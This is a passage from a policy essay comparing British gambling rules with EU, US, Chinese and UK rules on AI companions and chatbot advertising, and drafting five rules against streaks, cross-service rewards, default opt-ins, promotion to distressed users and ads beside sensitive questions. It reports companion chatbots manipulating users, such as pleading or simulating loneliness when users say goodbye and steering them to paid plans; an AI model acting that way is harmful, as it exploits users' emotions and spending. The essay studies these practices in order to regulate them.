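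The case fails the fourth condition because €120 is an annoyance for most people. *Recital 29*, in the part of the Act that guides how courts read its articles, makes a ban even less likely. It excludes common and legitimate commercial practices, such as those in advertising, that comply with the applicable law.

A regulator could try adding up the losses, since Article 5(1)(a) also covers significant harm to a "group of persons". If the provider had a million users and the steering moved 5% of them to the premium plan, those users would together lose €6 million a year. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, treat scale as relevant to significant harm, alongside severity, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected, so a regulator could make this argument. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a case about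 thousands of small overpayments looks more like a matter for ordinary consumer law.

| Condition | Premium plan, €120 a year | Virtual-girlfriend app, $10,000 in purchases |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes | Probably |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, if the instructions are hidden | Depends on what the app said to get the money |
| Decision materially distorted | Probably | Unclear without the chat records |
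| Significant harm | No, for most people | Probably |

In the second case, the one Figueroa cites, the harm is easy to see, but proving that a manipulative technique caused it would take records that only the provider holds. Article 5 therefore works badly both for steering that a regulator can readily show, because the harm is often small, and for large harms, because their cause is often hard to establish.

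The British gambling rules avoid this problem because the ASA does not have to find significant harm. If it did, BoyleSports would almost certainly have won.

Article 5 is better suited to the worst designs. The Commission's examples of forbidden practices include a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and give unpredictable rewards, which encourage compulsive play. Slot machines work on the same principle. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from long chatbot conversations. A chatbot might reinforce someone's low mood over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook also points to evidence that labelling a chatbot as AI can deepen a user's trust in it, so the Act's disclosure duties may not help much either.

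### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would lower the threshold considerably. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which predates in-app purchases and subscription-based digital services. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal.

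Article 10 of the proposal would forbid online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour, even if they cause no significant harm. It would cover every trader with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), whereas a similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The upselling chatbot would be much more likely to break this rule, provided that regulators treat a chatbot's replies as part of the interface. They probably should, since the conversation is most of what a chatbot user sees.

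Article 10 might also weaken the chatbot's defence under the AI Act. Recital 29 protects only commercial practices that comply with the law, so a practice that broke the Digital Fairness Act would lose that protection. The regulator would still have to prove significant harm under Article 5.

The proposal adds a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including ten manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns. The ASA would recognise some of them, such as creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). An AI companion that treats cancelling as a betrayal comes close to the second. The Commission could extend the list of dark patterns without a new law, much as CAP can amend its code. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act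 and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but think it should cover the whole list of unfair practices, including offline ones.

They also point to a clarification in Article 3(3) that is important for companion apps. Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", and the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service is one. In the experiment on goodbyes, the people whom a chatbot kept talking bought nothing, so a provider could argue that they made no transactional decision. Under the proposal, staying in the conversation would be a transactional decision that the provider must not unfairly distort.

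Several provisions closely resemble gambling regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that paid loot boxes would have to disclose their odds, that traders could not offer them to under-18s, and that every player could turn them off. Virtual currencies would have to show their value in real money and stay off for minors unless a parent approves. The price-display rule covers items priced in currency that people can buy, so it alone would not stop companion apps from giving some of that currency away for daily visits.

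Another rule would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be expected to. The second condition resembles the mechanics test, because a regulator could judge whether a daily reward is likely to encourage compulsive use without measuring its effect on the average user.

However, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch puts the work on the user. The Australian trial of gambling messages supports this objection, since most people asked to opt out never proved that they had. The British opt-in rule for direct marketing protects people who never open the settings. An EU rule that left compulsive features on until the user turned them off would mostly help users who were already in control.

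### Vulnerable users in the proposal

The proposal would also widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) would add any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", so a bereaved or indebted person could qualify. The licence code similarly requires gambling operators to consider what else in a customer's life might make them vulnerable.

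But the proposal would not require traders to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is vulnerable or a minor. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to harm vulnerable people, but only where the trader knows with "reasonable certainty" that the person is vulnerable. Article 12 would apply the same standard to a ban on advertising based on profiling minors. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include one.

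Provision 3.4.3 requires gambling operators to look for signs that customers are vulnerable. Without such a duty, a trader faces less legal risk if it knows less about its customers. The EU had a good reason not to impose one, since requiring every online shop to assess its customers' mental state would be alarming. That reason is much weaker for companion chatbots, because users describe their troubles in ordinary use and the provider needs no extra data.

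The Commission could itself investigate infringements that span several countries and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities could also impose fines, with a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, leaving companies little time to redesign their products.

### Chatbots and children in Europe

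The European Commission had already proposed stricter rules for children on 17 September 2026, in its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that this would also apply to general conversational chatbots, so a provider could not avoid the rule by calling its product an assistant. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). The proposed maximum fine is again 6% of turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

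Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for a harm that may take months to appear. The Gambling Commission gave up its ban on incentives that lead to "excessive intensity" because of the same difficulty. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. If the EU wants to avoid having to drop a rule as the Gambling Commission did, it will probably need to supplement the general wording with lists of specific features that companies can check for before launch.

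### Companion laws in American states

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a breach can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. British gamblers have no such right when an operator breaches the licence code.

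An early version of SB 243 was much closer to gambling regulation. It would have required providers to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. Legislators amended the bill in 2025 to remove this requirement. That September, Josh Becker, one of the senators behind the bill, told TechCrunch the amended version addressed the harms without requiring anything companies could not feasibly do.

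His concern is fair for the phrase about encouraging more use, which could describe a chatbot that people use more because it is good. It is less convincing for unpredictable rewards, because a provider writes the code that decides when a user gets a reward and can tell whether the timing is random. The legislature could have kept the part about unpredictable rewards and dropped the phrase about encouraging more use, much as British regulators kept precise limits on bonuses while giving up on "excessive intensity".

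New York's companion law came into force earlier, in November 2025. It also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. It extends reminders to every user, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. Users cannot sue under the law, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

People in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged a few minutes a day, so a reminder after three hours would reach only the heaviest users. Those may be the right people to reach, but warnings have the weakest evidence of any tool for regulating gambling, and nothing suggests that someone three hours into a conversation with an AI companion would respond to them better than gamblers do.

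Washington went further in 2026 with HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. For minors, it requires providers to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". Its examples include prompting a child to come back for emotional support, simulating distress or loneliness when the child wants to leave, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Breaches fall under the state's Consumer Protection Act.

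This is the nearest American equivalent of the seventeen things gambling ads must not do, because it lists specific tactics that a provider can look for in its own product. It would clearly cover a plea like Nomi's if the user were a child, but it may not cover the "one more thing" reply, which relies on curiosity and shows no distress. Oregon passed its own companion chatbot law, SB 1546, in the same year, and it gives users a right to sue.

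At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) describes the FTC's position in October 2026 that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do. Gambling operators are similarly responsible for their affiliates' ads. The FTC's power over unfair practices has a threshold, though. Andrew Ferguson, now its chair, argued in an earlier AI case that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. That test would allow most upselling, as Article 5 does.

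### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates adults' use of companions as well as children's. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI in December 2025 and adopted rules in 2026. The draft barred providers from designing their products to addict users or replace human contact, and required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Providers also had to make leaving easy and could not obstruct a user who asked to stop, which would rule out most of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

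The draft also required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. This is the closest of the AI rules described here to the British duty to monitor gamblers for markers of harm. It is also more intrusive, because a bookmaker looking for harm examines bets and deposits, while a companion provider would examine intimate conversations, and in China would do so under a government that censors speech. A democratic country could borrow the duty to act on signs of dependence, but it would need strict limits on who sees the assessments and what else they could use them for.

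### Advertising by AI in Britain

The CAP Code applies to AI-generated ads as it does to any other ad, and it was applied to Midnite and its affiliate over their young-looking TikTok character. Advertising that an AI system delivers in conversation is less straightforward and involves two separate situations.

When an outside company pays for a place in a chatbot's answers, that is advertising in the ordinary sense, and the code requires marketing to be obviously identifiable as such. A chatbot that recommended a sponsored e-book without disclosing the payment would break this rule. A provider's chatbot may also promote the provider's own products. The ASA covers a company's messages in its own online space if they are "directly connected" with supplying a product. A Replika message offering an upgrade would probably qualify, but a character begging the user not to leave probably would not,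 unless the ASA treated the plea as a way of selling continued use.

Even where the code applies, an AI provider would face only its general rules, such as 1.3 and 8.5, not the detailed bans in section 16. A provider that broke those rules would have to withdraw the message but would not be fined.

Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court. It opened cases against eight businesses in November 2025 and called them proof that it acts when it says it will (Taylor Wessing's *CMA publishes guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026)). On 9 March 2026, the CMA published a paper on AI agents that lists dark patterns among the risks (Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026)).

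Sellers' ordinary duties also apply when they use AI. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, businesses should make sure that their agents can give customers clear information before a contract and, depending on the agent's role, send confirmations and renewal reminders for subscriptions. The CMA already has far more power over an AI company that misleads customers than the ASA has over a bookmaker, but it lacks a rule like the one BoyleSports broke, which would let it object to an honest, clearly worded offer because of the behaviour the offer rewards.

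### Paid suggestions from shopping agents

The main worry about AI shopping agents is that they may be working for the seller. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act would require these agents to disclose paid suggestions (Rijo, 2026, *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks*). Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, sees the duty as a way to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents".

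Under a second set of duties Dolejš describes, people using an agent for the first time would have to choose actively between confirming every contract, confirming only certain kinds (for example, those above a price limit), and confirming nothing. They could change the setting at any time. The definition of an agent would cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, and would still apply if the user approved each purchase.

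This closely matches the Gambling Commission's rule on marketing preferences, which also requires an active and reversible choice. It has the same limit, because a compulsive shopper can choose to confirm nothing, just as a compulsive gambler can switch on every kind of marketing. The disclosure duty may also have little effect, since the label in the e-book experiment had only a small one.

Some sellers have restricted AI agents without waiting for the law. On the day the Commission published its proposal, United Airlines changed its contract to forbid AI agents from buying tickets, seats or upgrades. Agents may still search and show prices, but the customer must complete the purchase. United gave unintended purchases as one reason, though its chief executive had also spoken of wanting to avoid "another middleman". The rule keeps a human decision before each payment, but it protects the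 airline's direct relationship with customers at least as much as it protects the customers.

### Companies' own rules on advertising in chat

OpenAI set out its own principles when it announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. It said it would label ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. It said advertisers would not see users' conversations. It also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who its systems predicted were under 18, or place ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The next month, Anthropic said it would keep its chatbot Claude free of ads.

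OpenAI's exclusions resemble the placement rules that British gambling regulation relies on. They also depend on a system recognising the topic, which can go wrong, as Smart Gravity's list of negative keywords shows. Someone in distress may ask about sleep or money without mentioning mental health. A language model should recognise such cases better than a keyword list, but only OpenAI can see how often it misses them.

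The promise that ads will not influence answers is the most valuable one, because almost all the danger in the e-book experiment came from the chatbot arguing for the sponsor. Like the gambling industry's whistle-to-whistle ban, the promise is voluntary and the company can withdraw it. It has some legal force while it lasts. If a company publicly promised unbiased answers and secretly sold influence over them, it would be misleading its customers, and both the CMA and the FTC could act.

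### AI rules and their gambling counterparts

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| AI rule | Who must comply | Sanction | Status | Closest gambling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): manipulative techniques | Providers and business users of AI in the EU | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force | CAP Code rule 16.3.1, which needs no significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b): exploiting vulnerabilities | The same | The same | In force | CAP Code rule 16.3.2, with a wider idea of vulnerability |
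| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10: manipulative interfaces | Any trader with an online interface for EU consumers | Up to 6% of turnover | Proposal | CAP Code section 16 as a whole |
| Digital Fairness Act: off switch for compulsive features | The same | The same | Proposal | Self-exclusion, though it covers one feature at a time |
| Digital Fairness Act: loot boxes and virtual currencies | Traders that sell them | The same | Proposal | Licence code limits on bonuses |
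| Digital Fairness Act: shopping agents | Traders that offer agents | The same | Proposal | Opt-in to direct marketing by product and channel |
| KIDS Act: emotional dependency | Providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Up to 6% of turnover | Proposal | Ban on presenting gambling as an escape from loneliness |
| California SB 243 | Providers of companion chatbots | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | In force | Safer-gambling messages |
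| New York companion law | Providers of AI companions | Up to $15,000 a day | In force | Safer-gambling messages |
| Washington HB 2225: manipulative engagement | Providers of companion chatbots, for minors | State consumer protection law | From January 2027 | The ruling against "Hey! Come Back" |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Providers of such services | Orders from regulators | Adopted in 2026 | Duty to monitor customers for markers of harm |
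| UK consumer law | Any trader selling to UK consumers | Up to 10% of turnover | In force | The Gambling Commission's power to fine |
| CAP Code, general rules | Advertisers, including those using AI | Withdrawal of the ad | In force | The same code, without section 16 |
| OpenAI's advertising principles | OpenAI | None of their own | Voluntary | The whistle-to-whistle ban |

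## Which gambling tools could be used for AI?

Five British gambling rules could be applied to AI systems, though each would need rewriting. The table shows each one beside a draft rule for AI.

| Tool | Gambling rule | Draft rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics test | Ads may not encourage frequent or repetitive gambling, whatever the typical customer does | A provider may not reward people for how often or how long they use a companion chatbot, or press them to stay once they say they are leaving |
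| Ban on mixed-product promotions | One incentive may not include more than one type of gambling | A provider may not reward spending or activity in one service with a benefit tied to another |
| Separate opt-in | Operators must ask about marketing by product and by channel, with every option off by default | A provider must ask separately about notifications, memory and personalised offers, with every option off by default |
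| Stopping promotion | Operators must stop marketing and new bonuses when a customer shows strong indicators of harm | A provider must stop upselling and rewards when a user's chats show distress or an attempt to cut down |
| Robust targeting controls | Gambling advertisers must have "very robust controls" to keep ads from reaching vulnerable people | A provider that carries ads must keep them away from questions that suggest the user is in trouble, and must be able to show that its controls work |

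Several people have proposed parts of these rules, mostly without drawing on gambling regulation. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that EU consumer law should cover manipulative and addictive design because such design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, draws on social media regulation. According to Tech Policy Press, Bernstein suggests a duty of loyalty to users and limits on addictive features such as unpredictable rewards.

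The most direct comparison with gambling comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. ITIF (2025) warned against over-regulating AI companions but accepted that loot boxes, tokens and other gambling-like features exploit children's inability to see that an app is manipulating them into spending money or time.

Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare the new chatbot rules in Australia, California and New York with OpenAI's own policies, and think Australia's method is the most balanced. There, industry drafts an online safety code, and a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approves it and enforces it with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. This resembles the arrangement behind the CAP Code. The Australian code mostly targets harmful content, but a similar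 code could contain rules like these five.

### Streaks, timed rewards and goodbyes

A streak is a count of consecutive days of use that resets to zero after a missed day. Under the first draft rule, a companion app could show users how often they had visited but could not reward them for visiting with currency, discounts or new features. Replika, Linky and Paradot would have to drop their daily rewards.

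The rule would also cover timed rewards. A gift that a character leaves at noon and takes back at midnight, for example, would work much like William Hill's same-day voucher.

Rules on messages to people who are leaving need more careful distinctions, because some of these messages are useful. The bingo site behind "Hey! Come Back!" told the ASA that the message only reminded customers that the site was still open and they were still logged in. The ASA replied that the message did not say "close the tab" or "log out". It accepted that inviting people back to a web page, for example to finish a purchase, would probably be fine in itself, but not when the page offered gambling to someone who might be trying to stop. By that reasoning, a chatbot could tell a departing user that a draft was unsaved, but a chatbot character could not say it would be lonely.

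The provider would keep a register of every reward, with the condition for earning it and the dates it was offered. Because a model writes the chatbot's goodbyes, the provider could not list them in advance, so it would keep the instructions it gave the model and a sample of replies to users who said they were leaving.

A regulator could check the rewards by reading the register and opening test accounts, as Rauh and colleagues did. It could check how apps respond to goodbyes by copying the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, in which each app replied to four messages from a simulated user before the user said goodbye. Two people independently checked the replies to these goodbyes for six kinds of manipulation, including acting as if the user had never said goodbye. With 200 replies per app, a rate like Chai's 13.5% is accurate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish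 Chai from Flourish, an app that produced no manipulative replies.

ITIF (2026) objects to this whole line of regulation. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy, called "addictive design" a made-up category in its statement on the Digital Fairness Act. He said there was no clinical evidence that such features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The Gambling Commission had a similar problem with its phrase "excessive intensity". It said in its *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025) that whether an incentive is acceptable depends on context, and that it could not find wording to separate harmless incentives from harmful ones.

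The draft rule avoids both of Grady's words. A novel can keep someone up all night, but its publisher doesn't pay the reader to open it 28 nights in a row. The licence code's deleted rule on the frequency and length of play also has usable wording. A regulator could replace "gambling" with "using the service" and have most of a rule.

Grady is right that this does not prove daily visits are harmful. The evidence on companion chatbots is still mixed, and a legislature would have to decide that the risk justifies the rule. The case for a precautionary rule is reasonable because it would remove only the reward for visiting, so providers and users would lose little. Limiting the rule to companion chatbots would not affect streaks in language-learning apps, where most people want the encouragement.

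### £5 for 28 purchases

Suppose a companion app gives users £5 of credit if they buy a £1 item, such as a virtual gift for their character, on each of 28 days. The user spends £28, which is 5.6 times the reward. A rule that copied the gambling cap of ten times the reward would allow this offer. The mechanics test would not allow it, because the user gets no credit without buying something every day for four weeks.

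The incentive to continue also grows over time. At the start, the user would have to spend £28 to get £5. After 24 days, the remaining four purchases cost £4, so even someone who no longer wants the gifts would be £1 better off continuing than stopping. Missing a single day at that point would waste the previous 24 days' progress towards the £5.

In general, if the user must make n purchases at price p to earn a reward R, a cap of c allows the offer whenever

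np ÷ R ≤ c.

Nothing in that formula depends on how the purchases are spread over time. It also lets a provider comply by making the offer more tempting. If a regulator lowered the cap to five, the provider could raise the reward from £5 to £5.60 and pass. These variations show how little the two tests have to do with each other:

| Offer | Total spent | Spending as a multiple of the reward | Cap of ten | Mechanics test |
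|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 for a single £28 purchase | £28 | 5.6 | Allowed | Allowed |
| £5 for a £1 purchase on each of 28 days | £28 | 5.6 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| £10 for a £1 purchase on each of 28 days | £28 | 2.8 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| £1 for a single £12 purchase | £12 | 12 | Not allowed | Allowed |

The last offer is poor value, but it is hard to see it making anybody compulsive.

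The cap on wagering requirements is only a rough model for the app. A gambler who gets a £5 bonus and has to wager it ten times stakes £50 but, at a house edge of 5%, loses only £2.50 on average. The app's user pays £28 and gets no money back, although the gifts may be worth something to them. A gambler would have to stake £560, or 112 times the bonus, to lose that much on average. The gambler also receives the bonus before wagering to withdraw it, while the app's user has to spend first.

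The effect of a cap on wagering requirements also depends on how casinos count stakes. Casinos often give games different weights, and the Gambling Commission describes a respondent's example in which each £1 staked on roulette counts as only 30p. If a customer had to wager ten times a £100 bonus and played only roulette, they would have to stake about £3,333 rather than £1,000. The Commission decided not to review its rules on weights for the time being. An app that sells its own currency could similarly make the price of a reward harder to work out.

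Caps are still useful because anyone can check compliance with a calculator, which addresses Wiggin's complaint about the lack of a clear line. A regulator could get the same certainty by setting a numerical limit on the behaviour a reward can require, for example by banning any reward that requires use or purchases on more than two days a week. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but providers would know how to comply and could not get around the limit by raising the reward.

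### Rewards that cross between services

A provider that runs a companion app and a video game might give anyone who buys a month of the companion 20 spins on a prize wheel in the game. A ban modelled on the British one for gambling would stop that offer, but would still allow a credit that the user could spend on anything the provider sells. It should cover rewards for visits as well as for spending, since the British ban extends to free daily games.

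This is the easiest of the five rules to check. The provider would list in its register of rewards both the service where the user earns the benefit and the service where they can use it, and a regulator could compare the two. Rajania's guidance gives ten sample offers and explains why each does or does not comply. An AI regulator could publish a similar list, which would be helpful if the regulator, like the Gambling Commission, did not approve offers in advance.

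The ban on promotions that mix gambling products has the weakest case for being applied to AI. The Gambling Commission justified it partly with evidence that people who gamble on several products are at more risk than those who gamble on one. Nobody has shown that using two AI services is riskier than using one, and bundles are often good value. The ban also relies on four established types of gambling product, whereas AI services have no established categories. A provider could merge its companion and its game into one app and claim that it was promoting a single product.

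A narrower rule would avoid most of these objections. Providers could sell any bundle for a stated price, since a user who pays £10 for both services has no other condition to meet. The ban would apply only to rewards that tie the relationship with a character to spending elsewhere, such as a love letter from the character for buying something at a partner's shop. This version is based on Figueroa's argument that the law should clearly separate commercial exchanges with conversational systems from non-commercial ones. That boundary suits companion chatbots better than a list of product types, and merging two apps would not remove it.

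### Notifications, memory and offers

British gambling operators ask customers for marketing consent by product and by channel. AI providers would need different categories, because much of the risk lies in how they use conversations. Memory, the feature that lets a chatbot recall earlier chats, is the best example. A user may want a companion chatbot to remember their sister's name without wanting the provider to use the sister's illness to choose an offer. The provider should therefore ask for separate consent to use memory in conversation, to use it for selling, and to contact the user through each channel.

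An opt-in rule for AI would have to cover notifications. The British gambling opt-in does not, so copying its list of channels would miss the main way companion apps reach people outside a conversation.

Another problem is that a chatbot asking for permission, unlike an online form, may be good at persuading people. A character could say that it hated forgetting its talks with the user and would love them to turn memory on. The Gambling Commission's ban on nudging customers at the confirmation step is a useful model. AI providers should put the choice on an ordinary settings screen, outside the conversation. The chatbot could explain the options if the user asked, but could not bring them up or argue for them.

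The provider would record the exact wording of the screen, each choice the user made, when they made it and any later change. A regulator could open a new account to check that everything starts switched off, then compare the log of messages with the log of permissions to find any offers sent to people who had not agreed to them. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* sensibly adds that providers should have to ask again if a change in the system or company expands how they use people's data or alters how they evaluate it. That would have applied to any new owner of Character.AI that wanted to use old chats to sell things.

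Three purposes and three channels make nine choices. Many people will find that tiresome and click through the form without reading it. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the EU's off switches for leaving the work to the user. That criticism applies much less to an opt-in, because a user who ignores the form gets no notifications, memory or offers, and the provider has to make the case for turning them on.

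Leaving memory off will make some chatbots worse, so a provider could reasonably ask once more whether to turn it on when a user first refers to an earlier conversation. But after the ruling in RTM's case, a clear click counts as consent, so separate opt-ins can't protect someone who turns everything on because they use the app compulsively. Providers should therefore also have a duty to stop.

### Stopping promotion when a user is in trouble

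The duty would apply to two kinds of signal. The first is an explicit statement, such as a user writing that they are trying to spend less on the app, which takes almost no interpretation to act on. The second is a pattern the system has to infer, such as growing distress, or repeated goodbyes followed by hours of further conversation.

Research on which patterns matter is at an early stage. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analysed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions and found that signs resembling behavioural addiction varied with the role the companion played. It suggests stricter rules for riskier roles, such as romantic partners. People who post on Reddit about their companions are not typical users, and their posts cannot establish a diagnosis, so the study can suggest markers of harm but not set thresholds. The licence code lets operators define "strong indicators" themselves. An AI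 regulator should not repeat that, and could at least require every provider to act on explicit statements.

The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) answers several practical questions that would also arise for an AI rule. Operators should extend the stop to all their products and, where relevant, to other companies in the group. The guidance exempts features that all customers receive, such as random bonuses within a game, but covers individually targeted offers. That distinction would not work for chatbots, which write every message for one person, so an AI rule would have to treat any sales message in a conversation as targeted.

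The guidance also covers people who are partway through an offer. If a customer has spent £25 of the £50 needed for a bonus when the operator spots the problem, the bonus is not "new", so the ban does not automatically apply. The operator must weigh fairness against harm, ignore its own commercial interests, and consider paying part of the bonus. In the invented app, a user flagged after day 20 could receive 20/28 of the £5, or about £3.57, and have no reason to buy anything on day 21. An AI rule should make this partial payment automatic.

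The ban on new bonuses applies only to monetary ones, although under the guidance, operators should also consider stopping non-monetary ones. Companion apps rely on non-monetary rewards such as levels and new features, so an AI rule would have to cover them.

Regulators should not require AI providers to end their relationship with a user, as gambling operators sometimes must. Fraser and colleagues describe users who reported emotional loss after OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's simulated affection, and a similar outcome at Replika. Stopping subscription offers is unlikely to hurt someone in distress, but losing a companion overnight could.

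For each flag, the provider would record the date, what it switched off, who reviewed the case and when promotion resumed. Data & Society recommends similar audit trails of the risks a system detects and its responses. A regulator could then test the provider with simulated users who say they want to cut down, and count the offers they receive over the following weeks. The licence code makes gambling operators responsible for monitoring even when they buy services from another business. By analogy, a company offering a companion app built on another company's model would be responsible for the app's compliance.

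As with gambling, even a good detector would wrongly flag many people. Fraser and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of interactions on its platform involve suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector caught every one of these but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. The number of false alarms for each real case would be

(1% × 99.85%) ÷ 0.15% ≈ 6.7.

That would be a good basis for withholding an advert, though a poor one for calling an ambulance. People wrongly flagged could still find the offers on the provider's pricing page and, as in gambling, should be able to contest the decision.

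### The same signal can protect or sell

The privacy objection to this rule is harder to answer. To stop promoting to vulnerable users, a provider has to work out who they are, and that information is commercially valuable. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) points out that AI companions gather intimate knowledge of people's vulnerabilities and emotional states. Providers and advertisers could use it to influence them. Goutbeek also cites research in which empathetic replies made people more willing to share personal information. If a system labels someone lonely at 11pm, the provider could use that label to keep adverts away from them or to choose when to show one.

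Users who knew that an app's provider was searching their conversations about illness, sex and grief might stop confiding in the app, including some who get comfort from it.

Some of that loss of privacy already occurs. According to Fraser and colleagues, OpenAI designs its interventions to respond to signs of psychosis, mania, self-harm, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. A rule controlling how providers use such signs could improve privacy where they already look for them, but it would create a new store of sensitive information at small apps that don't.

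Some safeguards would reduce the danger:

- The flag could only turn promotion off. Using it to choose, time or price an offer would be a serious breach in itself.
- The sales system would receive a list of people it may contact, with no reasons. Flagged users would be missing from it along with everyone who had never opted in.
- The provider would store the date and the effect of each flag but not the words that triggered it, and would delete the record after a fixed period.

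All of these measures have gaps. A sales team could notice who had dropped off the list since last month. Deleting the triggering words also makes it harder for a regulator, or a user who contests a flag, to see whether the provider judged correctly. The audit trails that Data & Society wants conflict with data minimisation here, so regulators would have to accept either less complete records or more data retention. Testing with simulated users helps, because the regulator can read those conversations in full without exposing anyone.

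A ban on misusing the flag would also miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, which needs no flag. So the regulator would need to test outcomes too. It could run pairs of simulated users who differed only in how distressed they sounded, and compare the offers, prices and pleas each received. If the more distressed users got more, the provider would have to explain why.

For selling inside conversations, it would be better to avoid the need for detection. If the law banned promotion within companion chats for everyone, as Figueroa would for undisclosed promotion, the provider would not need to know who was vulnerable. It could still sell on a separate page. Users who would have welcomed an offer mid-conversation would lose a little convenience, but that seems better than sorting everybody by emotional state. Detection would then matter only for other promotion, such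 as emails, notifications and rewards, and the default opt-in would already have removed many people from those. Where a provider did need a signal, it should rely first on users saying outright that they want to cut down.

### Ads beside sensitive questions

The fifth rule would apply to adverts and paid recommendations from outside companies. In the Smart Gravity case, the ASA held the advertiser responsible even though Microsoft's system had matched the ad to the search. When an ad appears in a chatbot, the provider should be mainly responsible, because the advertiser never sees the conversation and the provider both reads the question and runs the matching system.

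A list of forbidden words would not be enough, so the provider would have to record the topic its system assigned to each conversation that carried an ad, the version of the filter in use, and the results of its own tests. It would not need to keep the user's question.

The regulator could write a large bank of sensitive questions, many of them indirect, and count how often an ad appeared. If n independent trials all pass, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A provider that passed all 3,000 questions in a test would therefore probably fail on fewer than one in 1,000, as long as the test questions resembled real ones. Fraser and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, so even that rate could mean up to a thousand ads a week beside conversations about suicide. "Very robust" would have to mean something different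 for a provider of that size than for a small affiliate.

Goutbeek proposes an independent body to run this sort of test, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when it gave the Rover 100 one star that year, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. The new body could test several of the draft rules at once, including the one on goodbyes, in all the EU's official languages, since models trained mostly on English may be less safe in others. Ratings would probably influence users of AI companions less than they influenced car buyers, because someone attached to a particular character is unlikely to swap it for one with more stars. The ratings would therefore need binding rules behind them.

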